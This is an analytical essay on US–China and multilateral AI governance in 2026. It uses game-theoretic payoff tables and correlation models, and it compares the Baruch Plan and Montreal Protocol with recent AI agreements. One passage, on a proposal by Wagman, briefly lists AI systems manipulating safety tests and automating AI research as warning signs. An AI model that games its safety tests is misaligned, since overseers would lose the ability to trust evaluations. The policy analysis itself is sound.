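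The department lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The executive order had made early access voluntary, but other developers had now seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the government. AEI calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". By mid-October, Conner reported, the administration still hadn't published the framework for early access, so outsiders couldn't easily tell which models it covered.

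On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that his Justice Department would watch it closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had called warnings of an existential threat a "hoax" and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026).

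The speech is more consistent with the June order than it seems. A president who thinks AI will be more important than the industrial revolution has a strong reason to want to control it. Export controls left that power with the US government, whereas an international body would have given other governments a share of it.

### China's rules and its world AI organisation

Since 2023, China's generative AI rules have required any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The American order expressly avoided creating a mandatory check of this kind. However, the Chinese rules don't cover a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so a company could have a dangerous model for months before the rules applied to it.

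China has been much keener than the United States on international institutions. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later. Enodo Economics' *Everyone Is Watching the Wrong AI Race* reports that the organisation had 29 founding members, was aimed at developing countries and had attracted no major Western power. It began with more countries than the 20 that first signed the Nordic-led Call.

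The organisation is weak evidence that China wants to restrain AI, because China would have good reasons to found it even if its leaders saw no danger in advanced AI. Gallo and colleagues describe it as a way to coordinate regulation, but Chinese accounts emphasise wider access. *Beyond the AI race*, from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that China wants more countries to take part in and benefit from AI. Basing the organisation in Shanghai could also give China influence over technical standards and help Chinese companies win customers.

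### Do China's leaders expect superintelligence?

Many American analysts think China's leaders see AI mainly as a useful technology to spread through the economy. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) disputes the American technology industry's account of a desperate race with China to build superintelligence. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes AGI as less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers, who see AI as a means to other ends. It quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, without mentioning an end point.

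China's policies partly support this view. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 set a goal for the use of AI devices and agents among people and businesses to exceed 70% by 2027. The same summer, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying an Nvidia chip that Washington had just allowed them to buy. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would probably have wanted every chip it could get, although it might also have given some up to help its own chipmakers catch up.

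Some leading Chinese companies, however, openly pursue very powerful AI. DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate aim of the company's plans. That same month, Chinese standards officials issued a framework that lists loss of human control among AI's risks. Li has warned of losing control, Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, and Tsinghua CISS names loss of control first among the dangers of frontier AI.

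None of this is strong evidence about what the leaders privately believe. Companies' ambitions aren't government policy, scholars wrote the Tsinghua article, and a leader gives up nothing by warning foreigners about AI. But much of the evidence that China isn't racing is also indirect, and it dates from 2025, before Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. Chinese leaders may have changed their views by 2026.

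The two sides may also be answering different questions. A leader can fear losing control of existing AI agents without expecting superintelligence, or can expect superintelligence and welcome it. The public record offers better evidence that Chinese officials are somewhat concerned about control than that they expect superintelligence or plan to build it first. If this reflects their actual views, Chinese leaders might agree to report accidents well before they see any point in limiting AI capabilities.

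### Why a single measure of seriousness misleads

Both governments were taking AI seriously at home by September 2026, although it is less clear that China's rules assume AI is exceptional. Whether their responses look correlated depends on which question an observer asks.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Has it imposed binding requirements on its own AI companies? | Yes | Yes |
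| Does it support a world AI organisation? | No | Yes |
| Has it accepted limits on AI on condition that others do? | No | No |

The two governments appear to be moving together if judged only on the first question, but apart if judged on the second. They agree again on the third, where neither has acted.

Enodo Economics argues that the United States and China both fear where unchecked AI could lead, but that neither will sign a rule that would lock in the other's advantage. The United States leads in the most capable models, while China has concentrated on putting AI to use. A limit on new models might preserve the American lead or give China time to catch up, so each government can imagine being hurt by it.

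Forecasters can make large errors if they assume that a government that responds seriously to advanced AI at home will also accept international limits. Suppose each of two governments has a 60% chance of responding seriously at home, and one that does has a 10% chance of also accepting international limits. If the governments decide independently, there is a 36% chance that both will respond seriously at home but only a 0.36% chance, a hundred times smaller, that both will also accept limits.

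Action at home could make agreement abroad easier or harder. A government that has tested powerful models knows what to ask of other countries and how to check whether they comply. But learning to cut off foreigners' access to a model gives a government a new source of power over them, which it may not want to share.

### Governments without frontier developers

Like the signatories of the Nordic-led Call, other middle powers (countries with some influence but no leading AI company) would give up little by supporting limits on the most capable models. They would suffer from an AI disaster much as other countries would, and they have no say in how American or Chinese companies develop their models. In June 2026, people worldwide lost access to Fable because of a letter from one US government department, and their governments could do nothing to prevent or reverse it.

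Resentment of that dependence doesn't always lead to calls for restraint. At the UN in September, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers. He proposed that countries pool their money and computing power to develop a state-of-the-art open-source model, according to 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. Such a model would make its users less dependent on the United States and China. But the project would also add another frontier developer, and nobody could recall the model once people had downloaded it, so the plan is hard to reconcile with Macron's calls for stronger controls.

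Some middle powers have something that frontier developers need, even though they can't stop a company in California or Hangzhou from training a model. Henry and Shattuck's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* lists lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips, among the bottlenecks in chip production. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments of large markets can also set conditions on what companies sell there.

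Some middle powers also have good scientific relations with both the United States and China. Gallo and colleagues studied nearly two million AI papers and measured whether countries collaborated and cited one another more than their output would predict. Between 2000 and 2021, the United States and China grew apart by this measure, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel grew closer to both. Researchers in those countries may be able to pass on technical knowledge that American and Chinese researchers no longer exchange directly, though scientific ties don't necessarily give a government political influence.

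A middle power's support for limits on AI is weak evidence that the United States or China will follow. If Norway supports limits partly because it has no frontier AI company to lose, that reason doesn't apply to the United States or China. A call for limits from a government with a frontier AI company would be much more informative, because that government would have more to give up.

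## From simultaneous attention to coordinated action

Governments that all take AI seriously may still fail to agree. The chance of coordinated action is therefore the chance that every pivotal government takes AI seriously at the same time, multiplied by the chance that they then agree. A government is pivotal if an agreement would fail to achieve its purpose without it. A limit on the most capable models has at least two pivotal governments, the United States and China, but an arrangement for sharing test results could do some good without either.

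### Multiplying the two factors

Suppose one pivotal government has a 20% chance of responding seriously in the next few years and the other has a 30% chance. If both respond, they have a 30% chance of reaching an agreement. If they decide independently, the overall chance of an agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8%. If ρ is 0.4, the chance that both respond rises from 6% to 13.3% by the formula for pairs, and the overall chance of an agreement rises to 4.0%.

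This calculation assumes a 30% chance of agreement whatever made the governments respond, which is probably wrong. If an accident has frightened both governments, each has reason to want the other restrained and to accept restraint in return. Their chance of agreeing might then be 50%, which would make the overall chance 6.7%. If each responds because it fears the other is getting ahead, their chance of agreeing might be 10%, and the overall chance 1.3%. That is lower than for two independent governments, even though these two are more than twice as likely to be serious at the same time.

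In September 2026, Washington and Beijing both noticed AI executives' calls for slower development, but each suspected that the warnings served the other side. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called them fearmongering meant to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The tone softened within weeks, and the two governments agreed to talk.

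Once both governments have responded, a forecaster no longer needs ρ to estimate the first factor. The forecast then depends on whether the governments can agree and whether both stay serious while they negotiate. If each has an 80% chance of staying serious from one year to the next, and talks take two years, the chance that both are still serious at the end is 41% if they lose interest independently and 64% if they always lose interest together.

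### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether two serious governments restrain themselves depends on what each gains by racing. Suppose each gets 3 units if both hold back. If only one races and there is no disaster, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race and there is no disaster, each gets 1. Whether one government races or both do, there is some risk of a disaster that leaves both with −10.

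With a 10% risk of disaster, the average payoffs (A's first, then B's) are:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1, 3.5 |
| **A races** | 3.5, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. James Miller's two militaries are in this position. Trust would not help them, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

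With a 20% risk of disaster, the payoffs change:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1.2, −1.2 |

This is an assurance game. Racing is still the better response to a rival that races, but restraint is now the better response to one that holds back. A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44% likely to do so. At a 30% risk of disaster, that threshold falls to 22%. The game becomes an assurance game at a risk of about 13%, so a modest difference in how dangerous leaders think AI is can determine whether an agreement would hold.

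Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That describes the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating must also carry a penalty. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes to make cheating easier to detect and to penalize it more heavily. In the first table, a government gains 0.5 units by cheating on a rival that complies. If it has a 50% chance of being caught, any penalty above 1 unit outweighs that gain on average.

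Wagman also proposes that the two governments decide in advance when to slow AI development, instead of negotiating a permanent limit on its pace. They would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate safety tests. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. In effect, the governments would settle beforehand what counted as a common shock and what it meant. However, most of these signs appear first inside a company, where a rival government can't see them.

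### Is the race self-defeating?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. The usual reason for racing is that superintelligence would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they argue, a state about to lose the race might go to war to stop its rival. A system that powerful would also be hard for its own builders to control, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. In their view, the assumption that motivates the race also implies that racing is extremely dangerous, so a state that understood this would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

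In terms of the tables above, they claim that a government can't consistently believe in the prize of 5 without also believing in a high risk of disaster. This is a good argument against people who expect superintelligence and dismiss its dangers. It is weaker against a leader who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, since such a leader may see no reason for a rival to start a war over it.

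The argument also requires both governments to accept it. Suppose A puts the risk of disaster at 20% and B puts it at 5%. B then expects 4.25 from racing alone and will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race too, despite its own fears. Even if B privately agrees with A about the danger, A may not know it. So the governments need to agree on how dangerous racing is, and each needs good evidence that the other agrees. Trump's description of warnings of existential risk as a "hoax" makes that harder, whatever he thinks in private.

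### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states might hold one another back without an agreement. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals can sabotage it, first with espionage and cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. Each state expects this and so doesn't try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI states.

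The threat wouldn't have to be very reliable. In the first table, a government racing alone expects 3.5. If sabotage would leave it with nothing, a 15% chance of success is enough to make mutual restraint the better choice. This kind of restraint also depends on correlation, because a rival that isn't paying attention to AI won't prepare any sabotage.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may not be able to tell when to attack. A rival's decisive advance might come from a better algorithm that satellite photographs wouldn't show, while an ordinary expansion of data centres might look like a bid for dominance. If, for example, one large AI project in a hundred were a real bid, and spies flagged 90% of real bids but also 5% of ordinary projects, about 85% of flagged projects would be ordinary.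 Attacking any of those could start a needless conflict.

Sabotage may also only delay a project, and the victim can disperse or harden its data centres in response. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this and recommend building data centres far from cities, making clear which actions would provoke which response, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside. But governments would have to negotiate at least part of that, so deterrence would need some of the cooperation it is meant to replace.

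### How many governments it takes

The number of governments an agreement needs depends on whose effort decides the outcome. Best-shot problems depend on the largest effort, weakest-link problems on the smallest, and total-effort problems on the sum. Correlation affects each type differently. The chances below come from the earlier model of five governments, each with a 10% chance of responding, and assume that a total-effort problem needs three of them.

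| What decides the outcome | Example | Responses needed | Independent | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Finding and fixing a dangerous flaw | 1 of 5 | 41% | 21% |
| Total effort | Paying for research on controlling AI | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| Smallest effort | Limiting how capable models may become | 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.4% |

In the last row, correlation makes success more than 2,000 times as likely. People who want a limit on capabilities should therefore prefer governments to respond similarly, while those who think AI safety mainly needs one good research programme should prefer them to respond differently.

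A weakest-link agreement needs only the governments that could host the dangerous activity, but it needs all of them. In late 2026, that meant mainly the United States and China. If training dangerous models becomes cheap enough for ten countries to do it, the agreement will need all ten, so the same limit is likely to be harder to negotiate later.

Governments have an incentive to stay out of agreements on total-effort problems. Suppose each of ten countries can make a cut that costs it 3 units and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. No country gains by acting alone. If four act together, each gains 1 (4 − 3), and none wants to leave, because the remaining three would only break even and would probably give up. But a fifth country gains 4 by staying out and only 2 (5 − 3) by joining, so the agreement stops at four. The economist Scott Barrett similarly found in *Self-Enforcing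 International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such agreements attract many members mostly when they achieve little more than countries would achieve separately.

Trade measures can change this. If each member restricts trade with outsiders in a way that reduces every outsider's payoff by half a unit, a country that stays out of a five-member agreement loses 2.5 units, while one that joins loses only 2 on balance. Once there are five members, every other country therefore has a reason to join. A clause that binds nobody until five have ratified keeps the agreement from stalling before it reaches that number.

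Setting that threshold too high can keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it still isn't in force. If each of the 44 had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10%.

### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb had the full attention of both leading powers in 1946. In January, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose controls. On June 14, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the mines. It would send inspectors into every country, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

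Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls, and the veto would remain. On December 30 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it lacked Soviet consent.

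Each proposal would have exposed the other side for a time. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. A better sequence, such as one in which both sides gave up something at each step, might have reduced this problem, but it probably wouldn't have been enough, because Stalin's crash programme was already under way. The ten votes in favour made little difference because the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, withheld it.

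### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, agreeing to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists had warned since 1974 that these chemicals could destroy ozone, and in 1985 a British team reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, stood to gain from cutting them whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), reports an American government estimate that the protocol's cuts would cost the country $21 billion. The estimated benefits to the country were about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, mostly from preventing skin cancers, and about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part. European governments were more reluctant, but a small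 number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them, DuPont, had come out in favour of international limits in 1986.

The protocol then gave outsiders reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to stop importing products that contained them. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money and the trade restrictions probably both contributed, and their effects are difficult to separate. By 2009 every member of the UN had ratified the protocol.

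| | Baruch Plan | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What states would give up | The most powerful weapon ever made | Chemicals that industry expected to replace |
| Value of restraint if a rival refused | Strongly negative | Positive, at least for the United States |
| How to check compliance | Inspectors throughout a closed country | Records of production and trade |
| Pivotal governments | One refused | All eventually joined |

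AI is closer to the bomb in the first two rows. No substitute offers the advantages of the most capable models, and a government that held back alone could lose a lot. In the third row, AI is between the two, because large data centres are easy to find but it is hard to know what their owners are running on them.

Trade measures like those in the Montreal Protocol could help with AI because a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. Once the United States and China had reached an agreement, they could make other countries' access to chips or models conditional on joining it. But such measures work best on countries that need something from the members. They would put much less pressure on the United States, which has the leading companies, and China has responded to American chip controls by trying to make its own chips. They are therefore more useful for extending an AI agreement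 than for starting one.

The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline on June 20, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and about six weeks later signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so the hotline didn't cause the treaty. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on them. The crisis helped them agree only on bans that each side could check from a distance.

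### The dialogue between the United States and China

The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel is the only one of that autumn's AI agreements that both pivotal governments announced in writing. It was a small part of Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight items.

The official texts differ on more than the name of the dialogue. The White House said the next exchange would be "by" November 2026, and the Chinese government said "in" November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list doesn't mention any such agreement and refers to AI throughout. These differences seem harmless, since both governments evidently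 meant the same technology, but they show that each wrote its own account instead of signing a common text.

A more serious weakness is that neither government defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. It isn't clear whether an attack on a private company, like the break-in at Hugging Face, would qualify. Berkowitz adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said what either side would have to disclose to the other. A government could therefore stay silent about an accident without breaking its word.

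The White House also ruled out one way for the dialogue to grow when Michael Kratsios, its director of science policy, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who was more hopeful and thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to make US-China stability more durable.

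Even a vague channel could be valuable if officials use it. A trusted way to ask questions could correct some of the overestimates that speed up a race, and make an accident less likely to be mistaken for an attack. But a government can lie through a channel, so it doesn't replace verification.

### The November summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes contrasting positions, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, however, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

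The scope of what Trump and Xi agreed to is unclear because Bessent's descriptions of it differ. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then says it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. A missile defence system that fires on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the other two.

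The Chinese account contains none of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view. It uses the word "agreed" elsewhere, about drawing up an action plan for the wider relationship, so leaving the word out here may be deliberate. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

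In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A new understanding on all major operations would go considerably further. It would also be better evidence of a lasting common interest, because it would have survived a change of American president. But the promise would be easy to make, because neither government is likely to want a machine to start a war without permission, and an outsider can't easily tell who or what gave an order.

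On Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China's "dangerous" models. The two governments were thus cooperating on one AI question and competing on another within days, which is easier if the cooperation doesn't involve capabilities. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

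### The Paris declaration

On November 9, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed, as did four research and safety organisations. The United States, China and Britain were not among the first signatories. The declaration remained open to others.

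The declaration goes further than the dialogue. According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They also commit to publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format and creating a public store of testing tools and methods. They promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation.

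The declaration is political and creates no legal duties of its own, so its compliance clause is only as strong as the national standards it refers to. Those standards are already binding in the European Union, but much of the testing regime in the United States is voluntary, so a company there could comply strictly and still have few obligations.

The companies' signatures are more interesting than most of the governments', because two of the leading American laboratories accepted commitments that their own government hadn't signed. These signatures may be enough at first if the main purpose is to make test results comparable, since the companies have the models and most of the results. They aren't enough to limit what the companies build, because a company can withdraw when a competitor that didn't sign gets ahead, and Google, Meta and every Chinese developer were missing from the first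 list.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed the Manchester Compact for its 2027 G20 presidency, so nobody had joined it by early December 2026. The timing reflects a worry about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI without humans involved. In the committee hearing that Byrne published, Byrne tells Burnham that this has been the urgent debate of the past month. In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute describes how far such use of AI will go as "highly uncertain".

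The G20 has one clear advantage over the Paris group: both the United States and China belong to it. But it works by consensus and its declarations don't bind members, so either country could block the Compact or water it down. Stan reports that the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

Burnham's principle of human control is close to what Xi has said and to what Bessent says Trump accepted for military uses, so the G20 might endorse it. The American government, which rejects outside control of its companies, would be much less likely to accept the practical measures that EconoTimes lists, particularly independent safety checks. A compact based on the principle without the checks would include both pivotal governments but require very little of them.

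| Agreement | What it asks for | Legally binding | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Talks, and a means of contact | No | In | In |
| Military understanding, November | Human involvement in major operations | No, and no joint text | Says both agreed | Reports only Xi's view |
| Paris declaration, November | Common evaluation, published results | No | Out, but some companies in | Out |
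| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | Safety checks, incident reports, human control | Not yet agreed | Opposes G20 rules on AI | Position on the text unknown |

Of these four, the ones that include both pivotal governments require the least. The Nordic-led Call fits this pattern, since it proposed an international institution and neither government signed it. One would expect this if the United States and China were fairly likely to be serious at the same time but unlikely to agree on limits. In the example at the start of this section, the first factor would have risen well above 13%, while the second might be lower than 30% for anything stronger than a channel.

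### Reading correlation out of a forecast

A forecast of "an international agreement on AI" needs a careful definition of what counts as one. The September dialogue would already satisfy a loosely worded question, whereas a question about binding limits on training would require commitments that no government had accepted by December 2026. Two forecasters who agree on everything else could give 95% and 3% because they define "agreement" differently.

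Conditional forecasts are more useful here because they show what a forecaster believes about correlation. For example, a forecaster might give the United States a 15% chance of accepting binding limits on its most capable models by 2030, and China a 10% chance. If the same forecaster gives China a 60% chance on condition that the United States accepts them, the chance that both do is 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%. If the two decisions were independent, it would be 1.5%. Solving the formula for pairs gives a ρ of about 0.7.

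Those answers also imply a 90% chance that the United States accepts limits if China does (9% divided by 10%). Many people who were comfortable with the 60% might find the 90% too high, and would then have to change at least one of their other numbers. Dividing a separate forecast for a joint agreement by the 9% would give the second factor. If that forecast were 3%, the forecaster would be assuming that two governments willing to limit their own companies would still fail to agree two-thirds of the time.

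Finding out where the forecaster thinks the correlation comes from would take further questions, such as how likely China would be to accept limits if the United States did so after a serious AI accident, and how likely if the United States did so because a new president had campaigned on the issue. A forecaster who expects China to follow only after the accident thinks the correlation comes from both governments reacting to the same danger. One who gives nearly the same answer to both questions thinks that American restraint would itself change what China does, and that persuading one government could therefore matter a great deal.
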